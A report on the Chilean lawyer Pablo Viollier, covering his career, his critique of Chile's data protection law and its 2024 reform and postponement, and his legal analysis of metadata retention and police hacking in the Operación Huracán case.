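# Pablo Viollier: Chilean lawyer and teacher of data protection and technology law

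## Who is Pablo Viollier, and what posts has he held?

Pablo Viollier Bonvin is a Chilean lawyer who writes and teaches on data protection, state surveillance and technology law. He worked with Derechos Digitales, an independent non-profit that defends fundamental rights in the digital environment across Latin America, from 2017 or earlier until at least 2019. He has also taught law at the Universidad Diego Portales in Santiago, and since 2023 he has been listed at another Chilean university, the Universidad Central. Readers are most likely to come across him through a 2017 report on Chile's data protection law or a 2019 article he co-wrote on police hacking. His more recent writing deals with artificial intelligence and the personal data that developers use to train it.

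### Training and posts

The most reliable account of Viollier's training is a December 2019 author note at the end of *Cuando el Estado hackea* ("When the state hacks"), an article he wrote with the lawyer Valeria Ortega Romo (Viollier and Ortega, 2019). It lists a degree in legal and social sciences, the ordinary Chilean law degree, from the Universidad de Chile. It also lists a diploma in cybersecurity from the same university. In Chile, a *diplomado* is a short specialist course, well below a master's. He is also a qualified lawyer (*abogado*). The note gives no dates, so his year of graduation is unclear.

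Viollier's earliest dated work for Derechos Digitales is *El estado de la protección de datos personales en Chile* ("The state of personal data protection in Chile"), from February 2017, of which he is the sole named author (Viollier, 2017). Juliana Guerra and Vladimir Garay edited it, and Privacy International, a London group that campaigns against surveillance, paid for it. Neither the cover nor the credits page gives his job title.

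On 1 February 2018 Derechos Digitales published a column by Viollier about the government and the police. That year he and María Paz Canales also published an article in the public law yearbook of the Universidad Diego Portales on the retention of metadata, which is data about a communication, such as who contacted whom and when, rather than its content. Canales was then executive director of Derechos Digitales, a post she held from 2017 to 2021 according to WHO's short biography, *Maria Paz Canales*, but both signed the article as individuals.

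By the end of 2019 he was also teaching. The author note from that December describes him as a *docente* at the Faculty of Law of the Universidad Diego Portales. The word means "teacher" and doesn't indicate a rank or type of contract. The same note gives him an e-mail address at Derechos Digitales, which suggests that he combined the two roles. An e-mail address is weaker evidence than a job title, but given the signed report and the column as well, it is fairly safe to conclude that he worked with Derechos Digitales from early 2017 to late 2019.

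He then studied for a Dutch degree, possibly in the Netherlands. He lists his 2021 master's thesis at Leiden Law School, *Taming the Algorithm*, in the bibliography of *La compatibilidad del web scraping con los principios de la protección* (Viollier, 2025), an article on the automated copying of data from websites. The thesis is about how European Union enforcement mechanisms might make algorithms more transparent and accountable. The bibliography entry does not name the degree programme, and it is unclear whether he stopped working in Chile to study.

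He next appears in November 2023, when he and Pablo Contreras Vásquez spoke at the Universidad Autónoma de Chile's *III Jornadas Nacionales de Inteligencia Artificial y Derecho* (2023), a two-day conference in Santiago on AI and law. They discussed the right to an explanation in the personal data bill then before Congress. The programme lists both men under the Universidad Central, a new affiliation for Viollier, and gives no post for either. Viollier used the same affiliation for the web scraping article, again without a title. He was still checking references for that article on 10 November 2025, the latest firm date in his career so far.

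The 2025 article lists an e-mail address for Viollier at a University of Seville domain whose name begins with "alum". This suggests that he is or was enrolled there, but it does not establish a course or a degree, and the journal itself is a Seville publication. The article also lists his ORCID, a number that distinguishes researchers with similar names, as the one ending in 7974. The 2019 article lists that number for Ortega and one ending in 1453 for Viollier. One of the two journals has presumably made a mistake, so a search for his publications by ORCID alone could include some of hers.

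This report does not establish his titles at Derechos Digitales, when he joined and left, how long he taught at Diego Portales, or his rank at the Universidad Central. It also does not establish whether he has held any post in government or private practice, or what he has done in 2026. His affiliations suggest that he moved from advocacy towards academic work some time between 2019 and 2023, but he was already teaching in 2019, so the change may have been gradual.

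### Derechos Digitales

The organisation dates from 2005 and is based in Chile. In 2017 it described its main interests as freedom of expression, access to culture and privacy. It has since become more clearly regional. Derechos Digitales' *Memoria anual* (2026), its annual report for 2025, presents a team from more than ten Latin American countries, with specialists in technology, social science, law and communication. The organisation also gives money to others through a rapid response fund and a fund for digital rights in Latin America.

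Its methods have stayed much the same: research, publicity and pressure on public policy. *Derechos Digitales*, a member profile on the site of the Global Network Initiative, an alliance of technology companies and civic groups, says the organisation also tries to change private practices and takes an active part in regulatory debates in individual countries and across the region.

A policy analyst at a group like Derechos Digitales reads draft laws and decrees, works out what they would permit, and explains this to people who can still change the text. The longest documents these analysts write are research reports. Viollier's 2017 report is typical. It covers the law itself, each pending reform bill, and the ministries, universities, companies and civic groups with a stake in the bills. Derechos Digitales has also published reports on the sale of spyware in Latin America, by Gisela Pérez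 de Acha in 2016, and on press coverage of a discredited police operation, by Vladimir Garay and Zak Rogoff in 2018. Viollier and Ortega drew on both.

Shorter work follows the legislative calendar. A memo to a congressional committee typically goes through a bill article by article and proposes other wording. Comments to journalists have to be ready within hours, while columns let analysts argue a position at more length under their own names. It is hard to measure how much any of this work achieves. Viollier noted in 2017 that Chilean governments had invited academics, industry and some civic groups to give their views on data protection, but in forums that had no power to decide anything.

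Organisations like Derechos Digitales also issue statements and submissions under the institution's name alone. Viollier may have drafted some of these during his time there, but they count as the organisation's position, not his, even on subjects he worked on.

### Personal data and the secrecy of communications

Personal data are any information about an identified or identifiable person. Examples include a name, a national identity number, a credit history, a medical file, a photograph of a face and a log of the places a phone has been. An address that anyone can look up is also personal data, because the information does not have to be secret or embarrassing.

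Data protection law sets rules for whoever holds such information. It starts from the fact that companies and public bodies need to keep records on people, and it asks on what grounds they do so, for what purpose, and what the person concerned can do about it. Chile's first general law on the subject is Law 19.628, which dates from August 1999 and covers data banks in both public and private hands. As Viollier sets out, a person can use it to demand from the holder of a data bank:

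- what data it has about them, where the data came from, why it keeps them and who regularly receives them;
- correction of data that are wrong or incomplete;
- deletion of data that are out of date or that the holder has no legal ground to store.

The 1999 law is stricter about sensitive data, which nobody may process unless a statute authorises it, the person consents, or the data are necessary to decide on or grant that person's health benefits. A holder who misuses personal data must also pay for the financial and moral harm.

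A second statute, Law 21.719 of December 2024, reforms this system and creates a Personal Data Protection Agency. Congress had set it to take effect in December 2026, but that year the government proposed postponing it until 1 December 2027, according to Cooperativa's *Experto criticó retraso de Ley de Datos* (2026). Marcelo Drago, president of an association of data protection professionals, objected that the delay rewarded those who had not prepared. He mainly blamed the state, which should have had the agency in place by May. The Chamber of Deputies was still working on the postponement on 11 November, according to El Mostrador's *Datos personales* (2026).

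The official title of Law 19.628, "on the protection of private life", is misleading because the law regulates only personal data. The original 1993 bill also covered a person's image, family intimacy, home and private communications. The Chamber of Deputies cut those parts because it expected another bill to deal with intrusions into private life, but it kept the title.

The secrecy of communications is an older and narrower guarantee. Article 19, number 5, of the Chilean Constitution protects the home and "every form of private communication", and lets the authorities intercept, open or search communications only in the cases and ways set by statute. Viollier and Ortega use the legal scholar Daniel Álvarez Valenzuela's definition of a protected communication as a message from one person to others whom the sender has chosen, whatever its content or medium. The Constitutional Court has held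 that a statute permitting interception must define the cases beforehand and set out a procedure, and may not rely on generic situations.

The laws on secrecy of communications and data protection cover different conduct, as in the case of a telephone company. An employee who listens in on a customer's call violates the secrecy of communications, even if the speakers discuss only the weather. Data protection law applies if the company keeps the customer's address and payment record from billing and later sells them to an advertiser. The company obtained the data properly, without intercepting anything, and the dispute is about what it did with them afterwards.

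When Viollier began to publish, Chile's Constitution explicitly protected the secrecy of communications. In early 2017 it did not yet explicitly protect personal data, though some lawyers and courts derived that protection from article 19, number 4, on respect for private life. The rest of data protection depended on ordinary legislation, which Congress could change more easily than the Constitution.

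The boundary is least clear for metadata. A list of the numbers someone dialled contains no conversation, so it can look like another business record, but it exists only because that person communicated, and it can reveal a lot about them. Much of Viollier's work in 2018 and 2019 is about metadata and police access to phones and computers.

### Publications by date

Sources give a date for these publications:

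- **February 2017:** *El estado de la protección de datos personales en Chile*, a report for Derechos Digitales.
- **1 February 2018:** *Cómo el gobierno de Chile ha dado rienda suelta a sus policías* ("How the government of Chile has given free rein to its police"), a column for Derechos Digitales.
- **2018:** *La compatibilidad de la retención general de metadatos…* ("The compatibility of general metadata retention…"), an article on metadata and fundamental rights with María Paz Canales, in the *Anuario de Derecho Público* of the Universidad Diego Portales.
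- **31 December 2019:** *Cuando el Estado hackea*, with Valeria Ortega Romo, in the *Revista Chilena de Derecho y Tecnología*.
- **2021:** *Taming the Algorithm*, a master's thesis at Leiden Law School.
- **2025:** *La compatibilidad del web scraping con los principios de la protección de datos personales*, in the University of Seville journal *Ius et Scientia*.

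## What did he find wrong with Chile's data protection law?

In his 2017 report, Viollier argues that Law 19.628 regulates the market in personal data instead of protecting the people whose data companies trade. Chile was one of the first countries in Latin America to pass a data protection law, and he thinks it defines most of its basic terms correctly. He objects that it permits too much and has few consequences for those who break it.

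For the report, Viollier reviewed statutes, bills and legal scholarship. He did not survey companies or count court cases, so his evidence is much stronger on what the law allows than on how often companies abused it.

### A law for the data market

Viollier traces the problem to the 1990s, when business lobbied Congress heavily and academics and civic groups were mostly absent. He relies here on the law professor Renato Jijena, who wrote that interested companies and trade associations had directly advised the drafters. As evidence, Jijena noted that the sponsors said French and Spanish law had inspired them, but their text departs from both in substance. This shows that Congress weakened the laws it used as models, but does not by itself show that lobbying was the reason. Viollier adds that many of the exceptions to consent favoured the direct marketing association, but he cites no committee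 record for this.

Article 1 lets anyone process personal data for a lawful purpose, as long as they respect the law and people's fundamental rights. Article 4 requires a statutory basis or the person's written consent. The exemptions from consent are so wide that, according to some of the scholars he cites, consent is the exception in practice. Public bodies do not need it for matters within their remit, nor do private organisations for certain internal uses such as statistics and pricing.

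The exception that troubles him most covers "sources accessible to the public", which the law defines loosely as records with unrestricted access. Data from such a source need no consent if they meet any one of these conditions:

- they are financial or commercial;
- they come from a list of a category of people, with details such as profession, address or date of birth;
- they are necessary for direct marketing.

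A company could therefore copy dentists' names and addresses from an open directory without asking them. Data from public sources, which the law defines vaguely, are also exempt from the rule that data may be used only for the purpose for which they were collected, and from the duty to log requests for data made over a network.

Viollier's examples of abuse include advertising calls to people who never gave the caller their number, and possible discrimination based on online court records. He also cites a website that published people's names alongside their national identity numbers. Fundación Datos Protegidos, a Chilean privacy group, took the website to court in 2015.

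His other criticisms concern enforcement. Public bodies had to enter their databases in a public register, but companies did not have to, which made it harder for people to find out who held their data. Nothing stopped companies from sending data to countries with weaker protection. The law required "due diligence" in looking after data but set no security standards, so judges had to decide case by case what was enough. There was no data protection authority. The Consejo para la Transparencia, Chile's freedom of information body, monitored public bodies' compliance but could not punish them, and it had no power over companies.

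Congress amended the law repeatedly, and Viollier calls the results "patch laws". In 2002 it barred employers from rejecting most job applicants over their debts, but it created no effective way to enforce the ban, and the practice continued. A 2010 law stopped databases from circulating debts that people ran up while unemployed, but it did not help someone who lost a job and then fell behind on an older loan. He rates a 2012 law more highly because it restricted credit data to lending and credit-risk decisions, and banned their use in hiring, school admissions and emergency medical care. These amendments are probably his best evidence against the law, since Congress kept returning to the same abuses without changing the basic design.

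Viollier considered a 2014 bill that promised more data protection extremely dangerous for journalism, free expression and historical memory. It would have let anyone demand, without conditions, that search engines and websites delete their personal data.

### Correcting false data under each law

Suppose a woman discovers that a company's file wrongly records her dismissal from a job. Article 12 of the Ministerio Secretaría General de la Presidencia's *Ley 19.628 sobre protección de la vida privada* (1999) entitles her to a free correction, but she must show that the entry is wrong. The company has two working days to answer.

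If it refuses or does not reply, she can bring a habeas data action, a court action to enforce her rights over data about her. Under article 16 she files it with a civil judge where the company is domiciled, which may be far from her home. She must describe the infringement and attach her evidence. The company then has five working days to respond, and the judge can hold a hearing within another five and must rule within three days after that. Either side can appeal to the Court of Appeals, where the case ends.

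On paper this is fast, and she could get a first ruling about three weeks after her request. Viollier objected that litigation costs money and that people often do not know who is processing their data. The constitutional protection action was cheaper, but in 2017 she would have had to show that the error harmed a constitutional right such as private life or honour. He thought a constitutional right to data protection could remove that obstacle. Congress created one in June 2018 through *Ley núm. 21.096* (Diario Oficial, 2018).

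If she wins, the judge orders the correction and may fine the company 1 to 10 UTM, a Chilean tax unit that rises with inflation. The range is 10 to 50 UTM if the company broke the rules on circulating debt data, and 2 to 50 if it is late making the court-ordered correction. She can also claim compensation.

Article 11 of the Diario Oficial's *Ley núm. 21.719* (2024) sets out the new procedure. She sends a written request by e-mail or web form, proves her identity, states the exact change she wants and attaches any supporting documents. The company has 30 calendar days to decide and can extend that once, by up to 30 more. This is much slower than two working days, but she can ask the company to freeze the data in the meantime. The company must answer that request within two working days and may not use the data until it has answered.

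A company that refuses must give its reasons and tell her that she has 30 working days to complain to the Personal Data Protection Agency. If it never replies, she can go to the agency directly. Her first recourse is therefore a specialised regulator instead of a civil judge. If the company corrects the entry, it must also tell those it gave the false data to, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. The old law already had a similar duty.

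The possible fines are far higher. Alayia Trust, a compliance vendor, lists three levels under article 35, and *Los avances que traerá la nueva ley de protección de datos personales* (2025), a leaflet from Chile's national cybersecurity agency (ANCI), confirms the top figure. The UTM's value changes every month, so the peso amounts below use an illustrative round figure of 70,000 pesos per UTM.

| Law and infringement | Fine in UTM | Approximate pesos |
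|---|---|---|
| 19.628, ordinary | 1 to 10 | 70,000 to 700,000 |
| 19.628, circulating debt data unlawfully | 10 to 50 | 700,000 to 3.5 million |
| 19.628, late compliance with the court's order | 2 to 50 | 140,000 to 3.5 million |
| 21.719, minor | Written reprimand, or up to 5,000 | Up to 350 million |
| 21.719, serious | Up to 10,000 | Up to 700 million |
| 21.719, very serious | Up to 20,000 | Up to 1,400 million |

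Her case might not lead to a large fine, since these are maximums and the level depends on how the agency classifies the company's conduct. But even the maximum for a minor infringement is 100 times the highest fine under the old law. Viollier overstates the old fines when he converts them into dollars. He values 10 UTM at about 686 dollars and 50 UTM at 10,299, when five times 686 is 3,430.

### His recommendations and the 2024 reform

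Viollier's most urgent recommendation was a public authority that could act before anyone broke the law. He argued that people often do not pursue their rights, and that money cannot always repair the harm once sensitive data have been disclosed. In 2016 the government had announced a "relatively light" directorate under the Finance Ministry, citing the state of the economy. The agency Congress eventually created has regulatory, investigative and sanctioning powers, according to the law firm CMS.

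The table compares Law 21.719 with his recommendations, and with defects that he named without proposing a detailed remedy.

| What he asked for or found missing | What Law 21.719 does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A data protection authority | Creates an agency that can make rules, investigate and punish | Adopted |
| Effective penalties | Raises the maximum fine from 50 to 20,000 UTM | Adopted |
| A better procedure for individuals | Provides for complaints to the agency | Adopted |
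| Free, explicit and unambiguous consent | Requires free, informed, specific and unequivocal consent | Adopted |
| Narrower exceptions to consent | Drops the exemption for public sources, but permits processing for "legitimate interests" | Partly adopted |
| A precise definition of public sources | Requires that anyone can lawfully consult them, but gives only examples | Partly adopted |
| No direct marketing without consent | Lets people object, but has no specific rule requiring consent first | Partly adopted |
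| A register of private databases | Makes companies describe their data and purposes publicly instead | Not adopted |
| Rules on sending data abroad | Makes companies disclose transfers and whether the destination protects data adequately | Adopted |
| The OECD's data protection principles | Includes purpose, proportionality, quality, security and transparency | Adopted |
| Clear security duties | Names measures such as encryption and requires reports of serious breaches | Adopted |

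Consent is less settled than it appears in the table. Article 12 presumes that consent is not freely given if a company demands data it does not need for a contract or service. The presumption does not apply when consent to data use is all the customer gives in return, which seems to describe many free online services.

"Legitimate interests" could also become a wide exception. The law allows a company to process data on this ground only if doing so does not affect the person's rights and freedoms, and the company must prove that the processing is lawful. How much these conditions protect people will depend on how strictly the agency and the courts interpret them.

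Congress moved away from what Viollier wanted on registers. The reform gives the Civil Registry 20 months to delete the databases specified in article 22 of the old law, according to *Law No. 21,719 amending Law No. 19,628* (2024), a note from the Chilean law firm Carey. Article 22 set up the register of public bodies' databases. Each organisation must now publish information about its own processing, which is more useful to someone who already suspects a particular company than to someone who does not know where to look.

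Viollier also wanted civic groups to have a real part in drafting the new law. In 2012 the Economy Ministry had refused to release industry's comments on an earlier draft, and members of later working groups could not see the text that resulted from their discussions.

The overlap between his list and the reform does not show that he influenced it. Jijena had identified structural flaws in the law by 2001, and in 2015 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that Chile joined in 2010, warned the government about its delay. According to the official text, the law came from a bill by President Michelle Bachelet and a motion by five senators. One of them was Felipe Harboe, whom Viollier had described in 2017 as among the members of Congress most interested in the subject. Committees can hear outside experts, but it is not established whether Viollier testified on this bill.

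Viollier's clearest dated link to the reform is his November 2023 talk with Pablo Contreras on the right to an explanation. Article 8 bis of the final law gives that right to people subject to automated decisions, but the conference programme does not record his position on it. His opinion of the final law and its postponement is also not established.

Later writing has used the 2017 report mainly as a summary of the old law's failings. One Chilean publication from after the reform reproduces Viollier's closing list of defects, citing him, and then presents Law 21.719 as a long-awaited update.

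### The postponement

The agency missed its deadline of 1 June 2026. Law 21.719 was due to take effect on 1 December, and by August the big business associations wanted a delay, as Marusic (2026) reported in *La difícil implementación de la ley de protección de datos personales*. They argued that companies had no legal certainty without a regulator. Ministers were considering whether to postpone the whole law or change only the rules on the agency, according to La República's *Chile evalúa postergar la entrada en vigencia de la Ley de Protección* (2026).

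The government chose to postpone everything by a year. Its bill gave companies and public bodies more time to adapt but left companies' obligations unchanged, according to the Senado de Chile's *Protección de datos personales* (2026). The bill was also meant to give the agency time to issue rules, and it enlarged the agency's board from three members to five. The president appoints the members with the Senate's agreement.

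The case for some delay is fairly strong. The agency has to decide how people prove their identity when they make a request, and it receives their complaints. Without the agency, the woman with the false file could write to the company but would have no regulator to turn to if it refused. The case is weaker for duties such as keeping data accurate and secure, which companies can meet without waiting for guidance.

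Marcelo Drago, who opposed the one-year delay, told Cooperativa in September that any extension should last six months at most. He thought the government should have sent a new shortlist of board members for approval and set up the agency quickly. Companies that were ready would have to maintain their new systems for another year before the law applied.

Senators shortened the delay but did not go as far as Drago wanted. In late October, Rijo's *Chile's data protection law faces delay to October 15, 2027* (2026) reported that they had cut the 12 months sought by President José Antonio Kast, and that the agency's board seats were still empty. Congress then approved the new date of 15 October 2027, according to 24 Horas' *La ley se posterga, pero los riesgos siguen* (2026). The bill also provides for the board to be appointed early, and the government expects the agency to settle before October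 how the law will apply, El Mostrador's *Cámara aprueba postergar Ley de Protección de Datos Personales* (2026) reported on 19 November. Two days later, a column in El Mostrador, *Ley de Datos Personales* (2026), argued that the extra ten and a half months made sense only if the state used them to appoint the board, set up the agency and publish its guidance on time.

The bill was ready to become law by 19 November, but there is no confirmation that the government promulgated and published it before 1 December. If it did, the old version of Law 19.628 remains in force until 15 October 2027, and anyone whose correction request fails still has to go to court.

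## What did he argue about police hacking and the retention of communications data?

Viollier's two academic articles on surveillance start from actions the Chilean state took in 2017. He and María Paz Canales wrote about a decree that would have required companies to keep records of everyone's communications. He and Valeria Ortega then asked whether the police may hack a suspect's phone. The main objection in both articles is that the state was restricting the secrecy of communications without a law that clearly allowed it.

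### The spy decree

In 2017 the government of Michelle Bachelet drew up Decree 866, a regulation on the interception of communications that civil society groups called the *decreto espía*, or spy decree. Canales and Viollier analysed it in the Universidad Diego Portales' *Anuario de Derecho Público 2018*. A note there lists Viollier as a public policy analyst at Derechos Digitales.

Internet providers already had to keep some metadata. Article 222 of the Criminal Procedure Code required them to record the IP numbers of their customers' connections, which identify a connection to the internet, and to hold them for prosecutors for at least a year. The decree raised the minimum to two years and added:

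- the subscriber's administrative and financial details;
- the origin and destination of each communication;
- its date, time, duration and type;
- the devices involved and their location;
- anything else that a technical standard might require.

It also reached well beyond telecommunications companies. Anyone who gave other people access to the internet, including a café with wifi, could have had to keep such data. The authors pointed out that small providers might lack the money and skill to do this. They also worried that a university might have to store data on its students for the authorities, or that a trade union might have to do the same for its members.

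Another clause barred companies from using technology that made interception harder, which would have discouraged encryption. A 2005 decree already contained the same wording. Canales and Viollier argued that the wording had lapsed in 2010, when Congress required providers to try to protect users' privacy and the security of the network.

Mahmud Aleuy, then undersecretary of the interior, defended the decree by saying that it covered records about communications, not their content. Canales and Viollier replied that these records, or metadata, can reveal as much as content when combined. A single call record is fairly neutral, but two years of records with locations can show where a person lives, whom they see and how they spend their days. The Court of Justice of the European Union reasoned similarly in April 2014, when it struck down the EU directive on data retention. That directive had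 let countries require retention for six months to two years, so the Chilean decree's two-year minimum would have matched the longest period the directive allowed.

They argued mainly from the proportionality test, under which a limit on a right must be suitable for its aim, necessary and not excessive. They thought the decree excessive because it covered every phone and internet user, most of whom were not suspected of anything. In their view this reversed the presumption of innocence, since companies would store everyone's data in case somebody later became a suspect. They also saw a paradox in the existing rules, under which a prosecutor needed a judge's order and a serious crime to listen to one suspect's calls, but companies had to keep metadata on all their internet customers without either.

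A measure is necessary only if no less harmful one would do, and the authors said there was no body of evidence that retention helps to fight crime. They cited a US government oversight board, which reported in 2014 that the benefit was hard to quantify, and European research which found that police ask for metadata within about three months. They concluded that nothing seemed to justify keeping it longer. This is the weaker part of their case, because a benefit that is hard to measure may still be real, and the three-month figure supports a short retention period better than it supports none.

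The decree also did not explicitly require a court order for access to the data. It offered the data to any institution with legal power to request them, although Canales and Viollier said that only the prosecution service had that power. Article 222 does not mention an order for metadata, but article 9 of the same code requires one for any investigative step that restricts constitutional rights. Canales and Viollier read the two together and concluded that police and prosecutors always need an order. Research by Latin American civil society groups in 2016 found that some Chilean providers thought a prosecutor's request was enough. By 2018 two companies had published their criteria, and both required an order.

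The decree never took effect because the Contraloría General de la República, which checks that decrees are lawful before they come into force, rejected it on 24 November 2017. It objected that the decree regulated matters reserved for statutes, including data retention and the powers of judges and prosecutors. It also criticised the loose wording about which authorities could access the data. It did not rule on the two-year period or the list of data, so the claim that these violated fundamental rights is Canales and Viollier's own. The government could still have put the same rules to Congress as a bill.

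The rejection left the one-year rule in place, and the authors wanted Congress to change it too. Under their proposal, companies would keep metadata only on particular suspects, after the authorities had justified each case. The offence would have to be as serious as the law requires for phone tapping. A maximum retention period would replace the minimum, and companies would have to delete the data when that period ended.

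Under such a system, an order saves only the data a company still has when the order arrives. Police who identify a suspect months after a crime may find that the records are gone, a problem the article does not discuss.

### Operación Huracán

On 23 September 2017 police arrested eight leaders and community members of the Mapuche, Chile's largest indigenous people, and accused them of terrorist conspiracy and arson. The main evidence was WhatsApp and Telegram messages that Carabineros, the national police, said they had intercepted. The messages appeared to discuss attacks and smuggling guns from Argentina, and the press published them within days. In October the Supreme Court ordered the detainees' release.

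Specialists doubted from the start that the police could read encrypted messages. As Viollier and Ortega recount, Carabineros gave three explanations:

1. They had intercepted the messages in transit. This would have meant breaking the applications' encryption, which no police force was known to have done.
2. They had used a program that records what someone types. Such a program captures only one side of a conversation, so they would have had to infect the phones of both people.
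3. They had used a program called Antorcha ("torch"), which took control of a suspect's phone and copied messages before the application encrypted them. Fake advertising links supposedly installed it.

Antorcha's supposed creator was Alex Smith, an agricultural engineer who worked for the police. He tried to demonstrate it on national television, but the test did not go ahead because, he said, someone had hacked the server. In June 2018 he admitted that Antorcha had never existed. A special commission of the Chamber of Deputies concluded that the police intelligence unit had staged the operation to incriminate Mapuche people.

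The criminal trial began only in March 2025. On 9 January 2026 the court in Temuco convicted six people and acquitted five officials of the police forensic laboratory, according to El Ciudadano's *Sentencing for Those Behind the Hurricane Case to Be Announced This Thursday* (2026).

| Defendant | Role in 2017 | Counts | Prison term prosecutors requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gonzalo Blu | General, national intelligence director | 5 of forgery, 3 of obstruction | 13 years |
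| Patricio Marín | Major, head of operational intelligence in Araucanía | 5 of forgery, 3 of obstruction | 13 years |
| Leonardo Osses | Captain | 9 of forgery, 7 of obstruction | 16 years |
| Marcelo Teuber | Colonel | 1 of forgery, 1 of obstruction | 7 years |
| Manuel Riquelme | Corporal | 1 of forgery, 1 of obstruction | 7 years |
| Alex Smith | Civilian employee | 9 of forgery, 9 of obstruction (1 aggravated), 1 of using a false document | 19 years |

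Fidel Tranamil, a Mapuche spiritual leader and one of the victims, was not satisfied. He said the people politically responsible were missing, and he would have liked to see Aleuy and the ministers of the time in the dock. None of them was a defendant in this trial.

The court issued its sentence in April 2026, but the convictions were still not final in October. By then the case had been stalled for six months because the Temuco appeal judges were disqualified, BioBioChile reported in *Causa de Operación Huracán lleva 6 meses detenida por inhabilidad* (2026). On 8 October the whole Temuco Court of Appeals declared itself unable to hear the applications to annul the sentence. Defence lawyers had asked for judges who had not dealt with earlier stages of the case, Batarce reported in *Corte de Temuco se inhabilita para resolver recursos que buscan anular sentencia* (2026).

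In a related case, the authorities accuse a prosecutor named Arroyo of obstructing the Huracán inquiry. The investigation of Arroyo closed in July, according to BioBioChile's *Cierran investigación contra fiscal Arroyo, acusado de obstruir investigación de Operación Huracán* (2026), but that does not decide whether he is guilty.

None of the convictions is for hacking, because there was no working program to hack with. They do not settle whether Antorcha would have been legal if it had been real. Viollier and Ortega examined that question in 2019.

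### Whether the police may hack a suspect

Carabineros said that the intelligence law, Law 19.974, authorised the operation. This law governs the state's intelligence system and gives its agencies special powers to obtain information. Smith told an interviewer that he had asked whether he could legally trick people into giving up access to their accounts, and was told that this law allowed it.

The police also had a practical reason to want such a power. Viollier and Ortega accept that phone tapping will become less useful as more applications use end-to-end encryption, but they do not think this need gives the police legal authority. The Constitution allows interception only where a statute provides for it, so the police need a law that specifically permits a technique, even if no law forbids it.

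The Criminal Procedure Code does not permit hacking. It lets prosecutors seize letters and e-mails, obtain copies of messages from communications companies, and intercept calls and other communications. For interception there must be:

- well-founded suspicion, based on specific facts, that a person has committed or is preparing an offence;
- an offence in the most serious class in Chilean law;
- an investigation that cannot do without the measure.

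A judge must approve each of these measures beforehand. They all depend on a company's cooperation or on intercepting a message in transit. The authors found nothing in the code that lets investigators bypass the security of a phone or computer to read what is stored there.

The intelligence law is broader. Article 24 lets agencies "intervene" in communications, in computer systems and networks, and in any other technology that transmits, stores or processes information. The article also allows electronic listening and recording. The agency must show that the information is strictly indispensable and unavailable from open sources. The purpose must be to protect national security or guard against terrorism, organised crime or drug trafficking. An appeal court judge must approve the measure in an order that gives reasons, names the people affected and specifies the means. The order can last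 up to 90 days and be extended once.

The authors base much of their reading on the difference between two verbs. The Criminal Procedure Code uses "intercepting", which means catching something on its way, while to "intervene" in a system can also mean changing it or taking control of it. They infer that Congress meant to give intelligence agencies wider powers than criminal investigators have, including some kinds of hacking. For example, an agency could exploit a flaw in a phone's software or try a suspect's password that had leaked from a website.

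Their inference is reasonable but not certain. The Royal Spanish Academy's dictionary also defines *intervenir* as spying on a private communication with legal authorisation, which would make the two verbs much closer in meaning. They set this definition aside in a footnote because it is only the fifth in the entry and, in their view, fits the rest of the law less well.

### Deception and malicious software

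Viollier and Ortega then consider phishing, in which a false message tricks someone into giving up a password or installing a program. They conclude that the intelligence law does not allow it, because under Chilean law the state can deceive a suspect only when a provision expressly allows it. The drug trafficking law allows undercover officers and simulated drug purchases, and article 31 of the intelligence law allows agents to hide their identity. Article 24 has no similar provision for deceiving people to get into their devices.

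This is probably their strongest argument, because it rests on a contrast within a single statute. If Congress had thought the general power to intervene in systems included deception, it would have had less reason to authorise undercover agents separately. They also criticise article 31 because it lets agencies use undercover agents without asking a judge first.

They reject malware as disproportionate. The Constitution forbids laws that damage the essence of a right, and the Constitutional Court has held since 1987 that this happens when a restriction leaves the right unrecognisable. To show how much malware can expose, they cite Gisela Pérez de Acha's 2016 report on a spying program that the company Hacking Team sold to governments. (They wrongly say it is also called Pegasus, which is a different company's product.) The program gave access to a person's calls, messages, passwords, camera,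 microphone and location. Such access would destroy the suspect's privacy and expose everyone who had written to them.

Malware can also change what is on a device, which makes it hard to prove that evidence is genuine. This concern had a concrete basis in Operación Huracán, where the supposed conversations were in files that anyone could edit, and someone had altered them.

The police said Antorcha reached phones through deception and then took control of them. Each of these would have made it illegal, even if it had worked and a judge had approved it.

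The distinction between permitted hacking and forbidden malware is harder to defend. An agency that enters a phone through a software flaw can see much the same photographs and messages as one that installs a program, so the argument about the amount of private information applies to both. Malware's power to alter data is a better reason for treating it differently. But the paper's example is a program that takes everything, and it is less clear that a tool limited to one conversation for a few days would destroy the right to privacy.

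They are also not certain that the law permits hacking. They say that article 24 could cover it, but that the parts on computer systems and "any other" technology are too vague to meet the Constitutional Court's standards. On that view, an agency that relied on article 24 to exploit a software flaw could lose a constitutional challenge.

### Intelligence as evidence, and the proposed safeguards

Prosecutors regularly used reports made under the intelligence law as evidence in criminal trials, and Viollier wrote a memo to the deputies' commission on why they should not. The 2019 article gives the main reasons. The intelligence powers are more intrusive than those in the Criminal Procedure Code and serve a different purpose, and they let Carabineros produce evidence without a prosecutor's supervision. If that evidence is admissible, police have an incentive to use the intelligence law whenever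 the code is too strict. In his February 2018 column, Viollier had already discussed whether the practice conflicts with the principle that police forces do not deliberate, meaning they carry out decisions rather than make policy.

The objection is less convincing when agencies come across evidence of a serious crime while lawfully investigating a security threat. A complete ban would keep that evidence out of court even if a judge had approved the surveillance and nobody had tampered with the results. But Operación Huracán shows the danger, because prosecutors relied on police intelligence reports that turned out to be invented.

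Viollier and Ortega do not propose to ban all state hacking. They want Congress to rewrite article 24 so that it specifies what information agencies may obtain, by what method and under what conditions. Hacking should be exceptional, and agencies should have to use the least intrusive method available. The authors also recommend that:

- appeal court judges examine the merits of each request, not only its form;
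- a court review each operation afterwards;
- independent auditors check how agencies use the power;
- the authorities regularly publish statistics;
- the law forbid agencies to add, change or delete data on a device, unless they must do so to gain access, in which case they must record it.

The exception in the last item is hard to reconcile with the rejection of malware, since installing a program also changes a device. Presumably the authors would allow a small change that opens the phone but not a program that stays on it to monitor the owner.

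These safeguards might have exposed the fraud sooner, though they could not have stopped officers from typing false messages. A judge who asked how Antorcha worked, or an auditor who asked to see it, would have had a fair chance of discovering that it did not exist.

Canales and Lara (2018), not Viollier, wrote Derechos Digitales' detailed proposals for a Chilean surveillance law, in *La construcción de estándares legales para la vigilancia en América Latina*.

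## How did he come to facial recognition and AI regulation, and what has he said about them?

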